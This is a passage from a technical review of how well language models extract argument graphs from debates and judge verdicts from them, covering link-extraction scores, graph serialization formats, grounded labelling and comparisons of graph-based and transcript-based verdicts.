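The models did worse on longer debates. With every prompt, their average result was best on the shortest act of *Twelve Angry Men*. With the fullest prompt, the average ρ was 0.43 on that act, which has 11 arguments, 0.28 on the act with 33 and 0.33 on the act with 39. With the plain prompt, the figures were 0.25, −0.02 and 0.10. However, three acts of one play are a small sample, and they differ in more than length.

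The order of the arguments also mattered. Sanayei and colleagues reordered each debate in five random ways that were consistent with its links, then ran Llama 3 70B again. The reference ranking stayed the same because its formula does not depend on order. With the fullest prompt, the model's ρ fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. The model had apparently been using an argument's place in the conversation to guess which earlier argument it was answering. A graph that drops the original order removes this clue, so its links have to be good enough to replace it.

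With the plain prompt, the models also ranked short DebatePedia arguments better than long ones. The average ρ was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. With three step-by-step examples, it was 0.63 to 0.69 for every quarter. An argument's position in the debate had a similar effect, but the examples reduced it less. Across quarters of the debate, ρ ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 with the plain prompt and from 0.41 to 0.72 with the fullest prompt, where it was lowest for the earliest arguments. A quarter of a typical DebatePedia debate is only three or four arguments, so the exact values are probably noisy.

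### Recovering the links

Sanayei and colleagues compared the list of links from the step-by-step prompts with the annotators' list. A link counted as correct only if it joined the right two arguments in the right direction with the right label. Precision is the share of the model's links that were correct, recall is the share of the annotators' links that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

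| Debates | Examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | None | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| DebatePedia | One | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| DebatePedia | Three | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men* | None | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| *Twelve Angry Men* | One | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| *Twelve Angry Men* | Three | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Without examples in the prompt, the models listed far too many links. GPT-4o found 75% of the real links on DebatePedia, but only 36% of the links it listed were correct. Adding examples fixed much of this. On *Twelve Angry Men*, one example and three examples gave the same F1 for the three models other than Command R+. The one-example average is higher only because Command R+ produced no valid list with that prompt and was left out.

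Even at the best average score, 0.71, almost three in ten links are missing and almost three in ten of the listed links are wrong. That score may also be easier to reach than it looks, because a model can get many links right just by sorting arguments into those for and against the root claim. In the breath-test debate, four of the seven links connect directly to the root.

Sanayei and colleagues observe that the prompts that gave better links also tended to give better rankings. The results for individual models on DebatePedia make the connection look loose:

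- With one example, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.74 for its links and a ρ of 0.33 for its ranking. With three, its F1 was 0.73 and its ρ was 0.54.
- Without examples, Command R+ had an F1 of only 0.09, yet its ρ was 0.47. With three examples its F1 rose to 0.72, while its ρ slipped to 0.43.

A model that can output the correct links doesn't necessarily use them when it ranks the arguments. GPT-4o may have learned from the extra examples what kind of ranking matches the reference, without getting better at analysing the debate.

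No model in these tests received the annotators' links, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge decides better with them. It shows only that models given a flat list miss much of the structure. Even a nearly perfect ranking can put the root claim on the wrong side of a threshold and so give the wrong verdict, while a ranking with many mistakes can still give the right one.

### How well newer models extract arguments and links

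Newer models find and label links better when they are given the arguments than when they must also identify them. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, asked models whether an argument was for or against a given thesis. GPT-5.2 was right 91.9% of the time on Args.me, a collection from debating websites with only those two labels. It was right 78.0% of the time on UKP, a collection of sentences on eight controversial topics, where it could also answer that a sentence was not an argument. Voting across four differently worded prompts raised accuracy to 92.4% on Args.me and 80.4% on UKP.

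The most common error on UKP was treating a neutral sentence as an argument. The models also had trouble with implicit criticism, which is common in debates. The UKP task corresponds to the links that run directly to the root claim, so it doesn't test whether a model can link the point about expedited service in the holiday debate to the passport objection it answers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how well language models label the link between any two statements as attack, support or neither, using 481 pairs from European Parliament debates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human label on 74% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 68% and Qwen3 30B on 64%. Two people labelled each pair, with a third to settle disagreements, and overall agreement among the annotators was 76.6%. Sonnet therefore agreed with the human labels almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Some of its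 errors may be defensible readings, and some debates may have no single correct graph.

Fine-tuning a model on labelled examples does not reliably solve the problem. According to *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), fine-tuned language models get the best results on the standard collections of annotated arguments. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested a Llama 3.1 8B model that other researchers had fine-tuned on eight such collections, it labelled only 21% of the parliamentary pairs correctly, while choosing among the three labels at random would have given about 33%. The model seems to have learned patterns from its training collections that didn't carry over to new debates.

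Finding the arguments in the text is harder still. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks, 16 of which involve extracting arguments and their relations. GPT-4.1, with a few examples in the prompt, had the best average F1 on those 16 tasks, at 0.597. In a separate test, models had to divide web posts into argumentative and other passages. GPT-4.1 scored 0.212 without fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned model, Mistral 22B, scored 0.270.

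The problem is smaller for a judge than those two scores suggest. A passage counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' passage exactly, so one extra word made it a failure, even though that word would hardly affect a verdict. Still, *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) identifies finding the passages as the main bottleneck, ahead of labelling the links. Its results improved substantially when the system received the annotators' passages instead of finding its own. Sanayei and colleagues skipped this step by giving their models arguments that people had already separated.

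The newest model in these tests is GPT-5.2. Later models may do better, but to build a graph from scratch they will still have to consider every pair of arguments, and most pairs have no link. Accuracy on selected pairs tends to hide this difficulty. Thirteen arguments form 78 pairs, of which about 12 are linked in a typical DebatePedia graph. A model that classified 90% of the linked pairs and 90% of the unlinked pairs correctly would report about 11 real links and 7 false ones. For a debate with 107 arguments and 106 links, the same model would report about 95 real links and more than 550 false ones, so only about one reported link in seven would be real. Prompts that make the model less likely to report a link would reduce the number of false links, but would also make it miss some real ones.

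### What one wrong link does to the verdict

The effect of an extraction error is easiest to see in the holiday debate. Bali (*r*, base score 0.5) won with a final strength of 0.81. The warm weather (*p*, 0.8) helped it, as did the expedited service (*d*, 0.7), which answers the argument about the late passport (*c*, 0.6).

Now suppose a model labels *d*'s attack on *c* as support, perhaps because both sentences are about how long a passport takes. The passport objection rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 instead of falling to 0.18. It is now stronger than the warm-weather argument, so the root ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.46, and Bob loses to Alaska because his rebuttal was counted as support for the objection it attacked.

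Other errors in the same graph have quite different effects:

| Error | Final strength of *r* | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | Bali |
| *d* supports *c* instead of attacking it | 0.46 | Alaska |
| *p* attacks *r* instead of supporting it | 0.08 | Alaska |
| *c* supports *r* instead of attacking it | 0.92 | Bali |
| No link from *d* to *c* | 0.60 | Bali |
| No link from *p* to *r* | 0.41 | Alaska |
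| No link from *c* to *r* | 0.90 | Bali |
| An invented attack by *c* on *p* | 0.74 | Bali |

A wrong label generally does more harm than a missing link, because it moves an argument to the other side instead of removing it. Errors tend to shrink as they propagate to the root. When the root has a base score of 0.5, a change in the strength of one attacker changes the root by at most half as much. In the example, *c* is too strong by 0.70, so the root is too weak by 0.35. If the root had other attackers with a combined strength of 0.5, the same error would change it by only 0.175.

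Larger debates, however, give a model more chances to go wrong. If a graph has 12 links and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 12 right only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). To have an even chance of a perfect graph, it would have to get about 94% of links right. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a model that misunderstands one argument may well get several of its links wrong together.

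An imperfect graph can still give the right verdict. If each of the three labels in the holiday debate has an independent 10% chance of being reversed, the graph is entirely correct 73% of the time, but Bali still wins 82% of the time. Some errors strengthen the side that was already winning, and some cancel each other out. How often an imperfect graph gives the right verdict in a real debate depends on how close the debate is, because a small error can reverse a result near the threshold.

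Cunningham and colleagues compared graphs of parliamentary debates with graphs of language models' summaries, and found a close result that changed when arguments went missing. One proposal called for the European Union and its member states to continue a programme of regulatory reform. Its strength was 0.47 in the graph of the full debate, 0.54 in the graph of Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in the graph of Claude Haiku's summary. With a threshold of 0.5, the proposal narrowly fails on the full debate and passes on either summary. The graph of Haiku's summary had three direct supporters for the proposal and only one attacker.

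Across two debates, between 19% and 53% of proposals kept the same balance of support and opposition after summarization. Many proposals had started with scores very close to 0.5, and any that started at exactly 0.5 counted as changed if its score moved at all. Haiku also labelled the links in all of these graphs, so some of the differences may come from its labelling rather than the summaries.

A judge reading the graph could catch some wrong labels from the wording of the arguments. For example, it could recognize that an expedited passport service does not support the claim that a passport will arrive late. But it would have to rely on the wording over the label, and a judge that readily overrules labels may also ignore correct ones.

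## Does the way a graph is written as text change how well a model reasons over it?

A judge model reads a graph as text, and the same graph can be written in many ways. Language models reason more accurately over some of these formats than others. The differences are large for small models, especially on tasks that require finding everything linked to one node, and much smaller for large models. Most of this evidence comes from graphs whose nodes are just numbers, so it only partly applies to debates.

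### What a serialization has to settle

*Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) divides a serialization into three parts. The node labels are the names used for the nodes when listing links, such as the letters in the holiday debate. The structure is the arrangement of the links, including the order of the lines. An edge list gives one link at a time, an adjacency list groups the links by node, and an adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a mark wherever two nodes are linked. The syntax is the notation, such as plain sentences, JSON or program code.

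A debate graph needs a further decision about the wording of the arguments. It can appear next to the links, or in a separate list that the links refer to by letter. DOT, a language that graph-drawing software reads, usually has the wording first and the links afterwards:

```
digraph {
  r [label="Go to Bali, not Alaska."];
  p [label="Bali is warm at this time of year."];
  c [label="The passport will arrive too late."];
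  d [label="The expedited service takes two weeks."];
  p -> r [label="supports"];
  c -> r [label="attacks"];
  d -> c [label="attacks"];
}
```

To find out what attacks the Bali proposal, a model has to look through the arrows for those that end in *r*, then go back to the top for the wording of *c*. An outline that groups links by their target avoids both steps:

```
"Go to Bali, not Alaska."
   supported by: "Bali is warm at this time of year."
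   attacked by:  "The passport will arrive too late."
      attacked by: "The expedited service takes two weeks."
```

The outline is easy to write here because each argument has at most one target. An argument with two targets would have to appear twice, or the outline would need cross-references.

A third version uses parallel lists, as some graph software does:

```
from: [p, c, d]
to:   [r, r, c]
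type: [support, attack, attack]
```

Now the model has to match entries by position. The third entry in each list together means that *d* attacks *c*.

DF-QuAD gives Bali the same strength, 0.81, whichever version a program reads, but a language model can give different answers to different versions because it predicts its answer from a sequence of tokens. Even a plain edge list can be written in many ways. For the holiday debate, there are 24 ways to assign the four letters to the four arguments and 6 ways to order the three links, which makes 144 different texts. A debate with 12 links has about 479 million possible link orders, even if the letters stay the same.

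### How much format mattered for an older model

*Talk Like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compared nine ways of writing a graph as text, mainly with PaLM 62B, a Google model now several generations old. It used random graphs and six kinds of question, such as how many links a node has or whether the graph contains a cycle (a path that returns to its starting point).

Two of the nine encodings numbered the nodes. One listed linked pairs of nodes, and the other listed each node with all its neighbours. Most of the others replaced the numbers with people's names and described the links as friendships, co-authorships or something similar. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts without examples.

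| Question | Numbered pairs | Numbers, grouped by node | Lowest and highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two nodes linked? | 45.8 | 39.6 | 39.6 to 49.0 |
| How many links does this node have? | 12.4 | 25.0 | 9.0 to 25.0 |
| How many nodes are there? | 18.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 to 24.2 |
| How many links are there? | 14.0 | 10.6 | 10.2 to 15.0 |
| Which nodes are linked to this one? | 19.8 | 53.8 | 4.0 to 53.8 |
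| Is there a cycle? | 71.6 | 68.8 | 68.8 to 82.0 |

The model did poorly on most of these tasks in every format. About 54% of the pairs in the first question had no link, so always answering "no" would have scored higher than the model did with any of the nine encodings. On the last question, always answering "yes" would have matched the model's score with the best encoding.

The fifth row is the most relevant to debates, because a judge weighing an argument has to find what attacks and supports it. Grouping the links by node raised accuracy from 19.8% to 53.8% without changing the nodes' numbers. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that grouping helps because it puts the relevant information close together. Grouping made the model slightly worse at counting all the links, though.

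Solved examples in the prompt could change the size of the gap. With step-by-step examples, the model counted a node's links correctly 75.0% of the time from the grouped format and 71.2% from numbered pairs, but at most 17.8% from any other encoding. Numbers may have helped here because the answer was also a number.

The wording of the question mattered too. When Fatemi and colleagues described a graph as a set of friendships, a small PaLM 2 model was 42.8% accurate if they asked whether two nodes were linked and 60.8% accurate if they asked whether two people were friends. But for PaLM 62B with step-by-step examples, asking about friends instead of nodes lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 38.6%, so a format that suits one model or prompt may not suit another.

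### Changing the labels, structure and syntax separately

The nine encodings often changed several things at once. Herbst and colleagues separated them, using 49 kinds of graph problem with 100 graphs each. They tested six models:

- Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which had no special training on graphs.
- G1 in the same two sizes, which is Qwen2.5 after training on graph problems.
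- gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, larger open models from OpenAI, also without special graph training.

All the models ran at temperature 0, which removes random variation between runs, so any change in a model's answer came from the change in the text. In the benchmark's original format, the 7B Qwen model solved 34% of the problems and the 7B G1 model solved 69%.

Herbst and colleagues gave each graph ten random numberings and sorted the links afterwards, so that the node names were the only meaningful change. G1's accuracy fell more than Qwen's, partly because G1 had learned patterns in the numbering. In one task, the model had to match nodes from one group with nodes from another. The first group always had the lowest numbers in the original data, which G1 could use as a shortcut until the numbers changed.

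If the root claim always came first in a judge's training graphs, and the claims supporting it were always labeled with the next few letters, the judge could learn to rely on that order. Its accuracy on graphs laid out the same way would then overstate how well it reads the links.

On problems with numerical answers, though, G1's answers usually varied less than Qwen's from one numbering to another. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mostly to G1 being better at the problems. A model that gets the right answer under every numbering also gives the same answer each time.

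Accuracy with a sorted edge list was close to accuracy with the original format, but an adjacency matrix often lowered it substantially. Adjacency lists helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The 7B Qwen model named a node's neighbours correctly for 72% of graphs with a sorted edge list, 88% with a sorted adjacency list and 32% with a matrix. The 7B G1 model counted links correctly for 97% of graphs in the original format but 25% with an adjacency list, which mentions each undirected link twice. The gpt-oss models' accuracy changed much less between formats.

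Shuffling an edge list hurt performance more than shuffling an adjacency list. On the neighbour task, the 7B Qwen model fell from 72% to 52% when the edge list was shuffled, but only from 88% to 86% when the adjacency list was. A shuffled adjacency list still keeps each node's neighbours together, while a shuffled edge list can scatter them, so the model has to search the whole list.

**Syntax.** Herbst and colleagues then kept the graph as an edge list but wrote it in four notations: the benchmark's plain text, JSON, and code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The table shows how much accuracy on a typical task varied across the four.

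| Model | Average standard deviation across notations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.86 |
| G1 3B | 9.69 |
| G1 7B | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 5.41 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.45 |

PyG was the weakest notation overall and accounts for most of G1's variation. It lists the start of every link in one list and the end of every link in another, as in the third version of the holiday debate. Herbst and colleagues suspect that models lose track of which start goes with which end.

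gpt-oss-120B averaged 88% with each of the three notations other than PyG. The 7B Qwen model did best with JSON, gpt-oss-20B did equally well with JSON and NetworkX, and G1 did best with the plain text it had been trained on. Larger models seem less sensitive to notation, but gpt-oss-120B also had less room to vary because it could solve most of the problems.

### Small models and knowledge graphs in 2026

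Two further studies support grouping links by node, at least for small models. In *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) asked three untrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate twelve properties of a graph, such as its density and average path length. The error relative to the spread of the values was lower with an adjacency list than with an edge list in seven of nine comparisons, and the correlation between estimated and true rankings was higher in all nine.

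A better format improved the models' performance modestly, but they remained too unreliable to use. In every configuration, the average error was larger than if the model had always guessed the mean, and the best rank correlation was only 0.31.

Training made a much larger difference. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (2026), Podstawski fine-tuned the same three models, and their rank correlations rose above 0.97 in both formats on graphs like those in training. The format mattered more on unfamiliar graphs. The gap was largest for one of the three types of random graph. When the models had not trained on that type, their estimates explained 70% to 80% of the variation in the true values with adjacency lists, but only 6% to 26% with edge lists. The advantage of adjacency lists also grew with graph size when models trained on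 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes were tested on graphs of up to 150.

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (Canedo, 2026) is the closest match to debate graphs among these studies, because its graphs also contain words. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". Canedo gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with 50 facts per question, and wrote the facts in seven formats. Canedo scored the words of each answer using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

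For questions that needed one fact, the best and worst formats differed by 0.234. The difference seems to come more from the names of the links than from punctuation or layout. Five formats gave readable names such as "country", while JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave only codes such as P17. Since the syntax and the names changed together, the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Length did not explain the result, since N-Triples was among the best formats even though it averaged 2,383 tokens for the same facts that prose gave in 644.

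For questions that needed three facts, the gap between formats was only 0.036. This doesn't necessarily mean that format stops mattering when reasoning gets harder, because the three-fact questions all came from a different benchmark than the one-fact questions. For 27 of the 43 longer questions in that benchmark, the supplied facts didn't include the answer, so no format could have provided it.

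The order of the facts made no measurable difference, even with 200 facts. Format affected mid-priced models 2.6 times as much as the strongest ones, which is consistent with the gpt-oss results.

Canedo also found that the instructions around a graph can matter more than its format. Canedo retracted an early finding that a graph made answers worse on questions needing three or four facts. In that comparison, the prompt with the graph restricted models to the supplied facts, while the prompt without it let them use what they already knew. When both prompts had the same restriction, the graph improved the score by 0.268 on three-fact questions, and the result on four-fact questions was inconclusive. A comparison of graph and transcript judges could go wrong in the same way if only the graph judge were instructed to rely on the arguments it was given.

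### Working out which arguments stand

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*, gave models graphs that contained only attacks and asked which arguments survive. This task is closer to reaching a verdict in a debate than counting links or finding neighbours, which are only parts of judging.

Their first task uses what is called the grounded labelling:

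1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave the rest undecided.

If we leave out the warm-weather argument, which is a support, the holiday debate is a chain of two attacks. Nothing attacks the expedited service (*d*), so it is accepted, the passport objection (*c*) is rejected, and Bali (*r*) is accepted. Without *d*, *c* would be accepted and Bali rejected. DF-QuAD, using the full graph, still gave Bali 0.60 in that case, because the warm weather could outweigh the passport objection. The grounded labelling has no scores and no way to outweigh an attack.

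The test graphs had 6 to 25 numbered arguments, with 100 graphs of each size. An answer counted as correct only if the model found exactly the right set of accepted arguments, so one mistake made the whole answer wrong. With step-by-step instructions but no training on the task, GPT-4o was right on 54% of graphs, Qwen2.5 72B on 48% and Llama 3 8B on 18%. A debate verdict depends only on the root claim, so the same models might get the verdict right more often than they found the full set.

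Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on 60,000 examples. Qwen2.5 reached 97% accuracy and Llama 3 reached 95%. Their accuracy was fairly stable for graphs of up to 25 arguments, the largest in the training data, and declined gradually beyond that.

The models' accuracy on larger graphs depended on what the training examples contained. The table gives the average for graphs of 26 to 35 arguments.

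| What the model learned to write | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | 68% | 58% |
| The result of each step, then the answer | 72% | 66% |
| The reason for each step and its result, then the answer | 85% | 80% |

The explanations made little difference on graphs no larger than those in training. On larger graphs, accuracy without explanations sometimes fell to around 30%. The models seem to have needed the explanations to learn a procedure that they could continue for more steps.

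Longer chains are difficult because an early mistake can affect every later step, even if the model carries out those steps correctly. Models sometimes invented an attack, forgot a label they had already assigned, or stopped too early. In the holiday debate, a model that accepted *d* and then stopped would never reject *c*, so it could not reach a verdict on Bali.

Each graph in the experiment was written in DOT, JSON or the more verbose GraphML, chosen at random. Li and colleagues pool the three formats in their main results, so we can't tell from them which worked best. The pooled results do limit how much accuracy could have differed between formats after training. If each format made up about a third of the test and all of Qwen's 3% of errors came from one of them, its accuracy on that format would still have been about 91%. GPT-4o's accuracy was 54%, so its differences between formats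 could have been much larger. Adding a picture of the graph to the text made almost no difference to a trained model.

### What should carry over to debates

The benefit of grouping links by argument is the finding most likely to carry over to debate judging. Grouping helped PaLM, the 7B Qwen model and the small models that Podstawski tested. To decide whether the passport objection stands, a judge has to find everything that bears on it, which is the same task as finding a node's neighbours in a graph, except that the nodes contain text.

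The links in a debate graph can be grouped by source, which lists everything an argument attacks or supports, or by target, which lists everything that attacks or supports it. Grouping by target should suit a judge better, because an argument's strength depends on its incoming links. The advantage is probably small in a debate with a dozen links, but in a European Parliament debate with more than a hundred arguments, the links that bear on one proposal could be far apart in an unsorted list.

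The poor results for matrices and parallel lists should carry over to debate graphs too. A typical DebatePedia debate has 13 arguments and 12 links, so a matrix would need 169 cells, nearly all of them empty. For 107 arguments, it would need 11,449. Link names are also an easy choice, because a debate graph has only two kinds of link, and writing "attacks" and "supports" in full takes little more space than codes such as −1 and +1.

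Several other findings may not apply to debate judging. The biggest losses in the structure tests came from counting links and calculating density, which a judge doesn't have to do. A model given bare nodes has to rely on the links, whereas a debate judge can often guess them from the wording of the arguments. This could make the judge less sensitive to format, but it could also mean the judge hardly uses the links.

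The arguments' wording also takes up most of the text. Thirteen arguments averaging 30 words each would come to 390 words, while 12 links of three words each would come to 36. Where the wording appears might therefore matter more than how the links are written. If the wording is in a separate list, the judge has to look up both ends of every link. The bare-node benchmarks can't test this, and Canedo's facts are short phrases, not whole arguments.

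The evidence on order is harder to apply to debates. Canedo found that order had no effect in knowledge graphs, but the facts in those graphs have no natural sequence. The order of a debate did help the model that Sanayei and colleagues tested without links. Even with the links supplied, order could bias a verdict in a way that graph benchmarks wouldn't detect. The model judges that Khan and colleagues used favoured answers in certain positions, so a graph that always lists supporters before attackers might favour one side.

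Training on the grounded labelling could also teach a judge to accept any argument that nothing attacks, however weak, because such arguments always stand under that rule. A judge of real debates has to be able to reject a bad argument that the other side ignored.

The strongest models seem to cope with most sensible formats, but the choice of format could change the result of a comparison between graphs and transcripts if the judge is as small as the 4-billion-parameter one that Elasky and colleagues included. This could be checked by running each debate with several sets of letters and several link orders, and counting how often the verdict changes.

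## Is the verdict more accurate when the same model reads the graph?

The evidence so far shows little or no gain. Han and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They had one model judge the same real debates from transcripts and from argument graphs. The model was right 74.38% of the time with transcripts and at best 75.07% with graphs, a difference of 15 verdicts out of 2,186. Verdicts computed from the same graphs were right 78.41% of the time, but most of that lead depended on an estimate from a second model that had read the transcript.

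### How the graphs represent the speakers

Han and colleagues turned each debate into a claim, such as "the petitioner wins", which the judge had to label true or false. They removed winner announcements, vote counts and similar clues from the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with extended reasoning switched off, wrote the arguments and acted as the judge.

The model writes the arguments in each graph from the speakers' standpoints, one per speaker at depth 1 and two more per speaker at depth 2. Each prompt contains the whole debate and everything that one speaker said. The model decides whether each depth-1 argument supports or attacks the root claim, and at depth 2 it chooses which depth-1 arguments to support and attack.

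The model names each link as it writes the argument, so it doesn't have to recover links from a finished transcript, a task in which models make many mistakes. However, the graph may not match the debate, because every speaker gets exactly one attack and one support at the second level, even a speaker who never answered anyone.

The model then scores the validity of each argument and each link. These scores become the arguments' base scores and the links' weights. The root claim's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, which reads the original debate and estimates how likely the claim is to be true. Perplexity Decider is a decision model, meaning it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

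### What the links added

The table gives accuracy over all six datasets. The transcript judge uses no graph, so it has only one figure.

| What the verdict draws on | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, read by the model | 74.38% | 74.38% |
| Argument texts only, read by the model | 75.07% | 73.92% |
| Arguments, links, scores and the decision model's estimate, read by the model | 74.84% | 75.07% |
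| The same graph, scores and estimate, combined by DF-QuAD | 78.32% | 78.41% |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the links. At depth 2, the judge that read the graph got 25 more verdicts right (1.15 percentage points) than the judge that read only the argument texts. At depth 1, it got 5 fewer right.

The graph-reading judge led at depth 2 because the text-only judge got worse. With the second level of arguments added, the text-only judge gave 25 fewer correct verdicts, while the graph-reading judge gave 5 more. That brought the graph-reading judge to 75.07%, the same accuracy the text-only judge had reached at depth 1 with fewer arguments and no links. Second-level arguments may be confusing without links, because the reader can't tell which earlier argument each one is about. If so, the links helped the model cope with the extra arguments.

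The 25 verdicts could also be chance. When two judges decide the same debates, only the debates where exactly one of them is right can separate them. Let *b* be the number that only the first judge gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a difference is significant at the 5% level if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With *b* − *c* = 25, this requires *b* + *c* to be below 163, so the two judges would have to disagree on fewer than 7.4% of the debates. Han and colleagues report neither the number of disagreements nor any significance tests.

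Even a significant difference would not have shown that the links caused it, because the graph-reading judge also received the scores and the decision model's estimate. The estimate alone was right 76.99% of the time. If the judge had always copied it, the judge would have been right on 42 more debates at depth 2, so when it disagreed with the estimate, it was wrong more often than right.

Two simpler methods that used only the transcript also did better than the graph-reading judge. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 75.62% accuracy, and taking the majority of five answers gave 76.44%. The majority vote probably also needs fewer model calls, since a graph of depth 2 for a debate with four speakers takes 12 calls just to write the arguments.

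Han and colleagues also gave the model the grounded labelling, which works out which arguments survive the attacks on them, and a credibility score for each argument. The model was right 75.48% of the time at depth 1 and 75.39% at depth 2. Its accuracy was therefore between 73.9% and 75.5% in every arrangement where it read the generated arguments and gave the verdict itself, however much structure it received.

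### Why the computed verdict did better

At depth 2, the DF-QuAD formula was right on 73 more debates than the graph-reading judge, although both had the same inputs. This difference is unlikely to be chance. The judge made 545 mistakes and DF-QuAD made 472, so exactly one of them was right on at most 1,017 debates, and even at that maximum McNemar's *z* would be 2.29. This calculation treats the debates as independent, which is not quite true here.

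Even so, the graph itself may not have been very informative. Han and colleagues tested two parts of their method, Qnt-Arg, by replacing the decision model's estimate with a neutral 0.5 and the separate scores for arguments and links with one joint score for each argument and its link.

| Root's base score | Scores for arguments and links | Accuracy at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model's estimate | Separate | 78.41% |
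| Decision model's estimate | Joint | 76.72% |
| Neutral (0.5) | Separate | 74.75% |
| Neutral (0.5) | Joint | 72.37% |

With a neutral start, the verdict depends only on the generated arguments and their scores. In this setup, verdicts from the graph were 74.75% accurate, and only 8 more were correct than when the same model read the transcript. With both a neutral start and joint scores, the graph gave 44 fewer correct verdicts than the transcript judge.

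The large gain in accuracy appeared only when one model scored the arguments and the other supplied the root's base score. When DeepSeek did both, the computed verdict was right 75.30% of the time, with 20 more correct verdicts than when DeepSeek read the transcript. When the decision model supplied every score, accuracy was 76.53%, with 10 fewer correct verdicts than that model gave without a graph. Averaging the two models' direct estimates did not reach the 78.41% achieved by splitting the scoring between them, so the graph may add something beyond a second model's estimate, but Han and colleagues don't give the average's exact score.

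The formula also shows when the arguments can overturn the estimate. Let *p* be the root's base score and *g* the combined strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers. If *p* is below 0.5, the claim passes the threshold only when

$$g \ge \frac{0.5-p}{1-p}.$$

Overturning an estimate of 0.4 takes a net support of 0.17, while overturning an estimate of 0.1 takes 0.44. In the debate on performance-enhancing drugs, the estimate was 0.385, so the claim needed a net support of 0.19. The arguments gave it about 0.23 with the two rebuttals and 0.17 without them, so it had enough support only when the rebuttals were included.

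Most of the benefit came from debates where the decision model was unsure. When the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.8, the computed verdict corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. Han and colleagues report this as a loss of 0.63 percentage points, which implies a group of roughly 1,270 debates. On the remaining 900 or so, the computed verdict corrected 39 more errors than it introduced, a gain of about 4 percentage points.

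The results for individual datasets make it harder to credit the graph. The instance counts are calculated from the reported percentages, except for Wikipedia's, which Han and colleagues state. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Instances | Transcript, one answer | Transcript, majority of five | Decision model alone | Computed verdict, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMV (online discussions) | 498 | 68.47 | 69.08 | 70.28 | 70.88 |
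| DebateArt (debating website) | 94 | 70.21 | 74.47 | 77.66 | 76.60 |
| CEDAR (Chinese debates) | 489 | 58.28 | 60.12 | 66.46 | 67.89 |
| IQ2 (public debates) | 105 | 59.05 | 56.19 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| US Supreme Court | 500 | 77.00 | 83.60 | 76.60 | 81.00 |
| Wikipedia deletion debates | 500 | 97.40 | 97.20 | 97.80 | 97.80 |

The computed verdict was right on 88 more instances than the transcript judge, and 47 of those came from CEDAR. But the decision model already accounted for 40 of the 47 without a graph. The computed verdict was right on 31 more instances than the decision model alone, 22 of them from the Supreme Court. On the Supreme Court cases, DeepSeek was more accurate than the computed verdict when it read the transcript and either took a majority of five answers or reasoned step by step (81.60%). The graph may have helped there mainly by adding DeepSeek's assessment of the cases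 to a formula that started from a different model's estimate.

### Other differences between the formats

These results can't show how much better or worse a model judges when only the format changes. The model wrote the arguments in the graph, so the graph might help the judge by including a good argument that no speaker made, or hurt it by leaving out a speaker's best point. Han and colleagues don't say whether the graph judge also saw the transcript, or how they wrote the graph out as text.

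The labels are another limitation because all six datasets record outcomes, not true answers. A format that helped a judge find false claims might therefore not improve its score. Some outcomes are also public, so a model may remember from training how a Supreme Court case ended, even when the result is deleted from the transcript.

Wikipedia makes up 23% of the instances, and the transcript judge got only 13 of those 500 wrong, so a better format could barely improve accuracy there. Without the Wikipedia instances, accuracy falls to 67.6% for the transcript judge and 72.7% for the computed verdict. Excluding them would make the differences between methods look somewhat larger but not more certain, because the number of verdicts that produce those differences would hardly change.

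Han and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred in the other datasets. A judge that always predicted the more common outcome might do well on some of them, as it would have on the competition debates that Liang and colleagues used to test Debatrix.

### Evidence with true answers

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have given one judge the same debates as both transcripts and argument graphs and checked its verdicts against true answers. The closest evidence comes from a separate part of the work by Han and colleagues, on fact-checking, which has true answers but no debaters.

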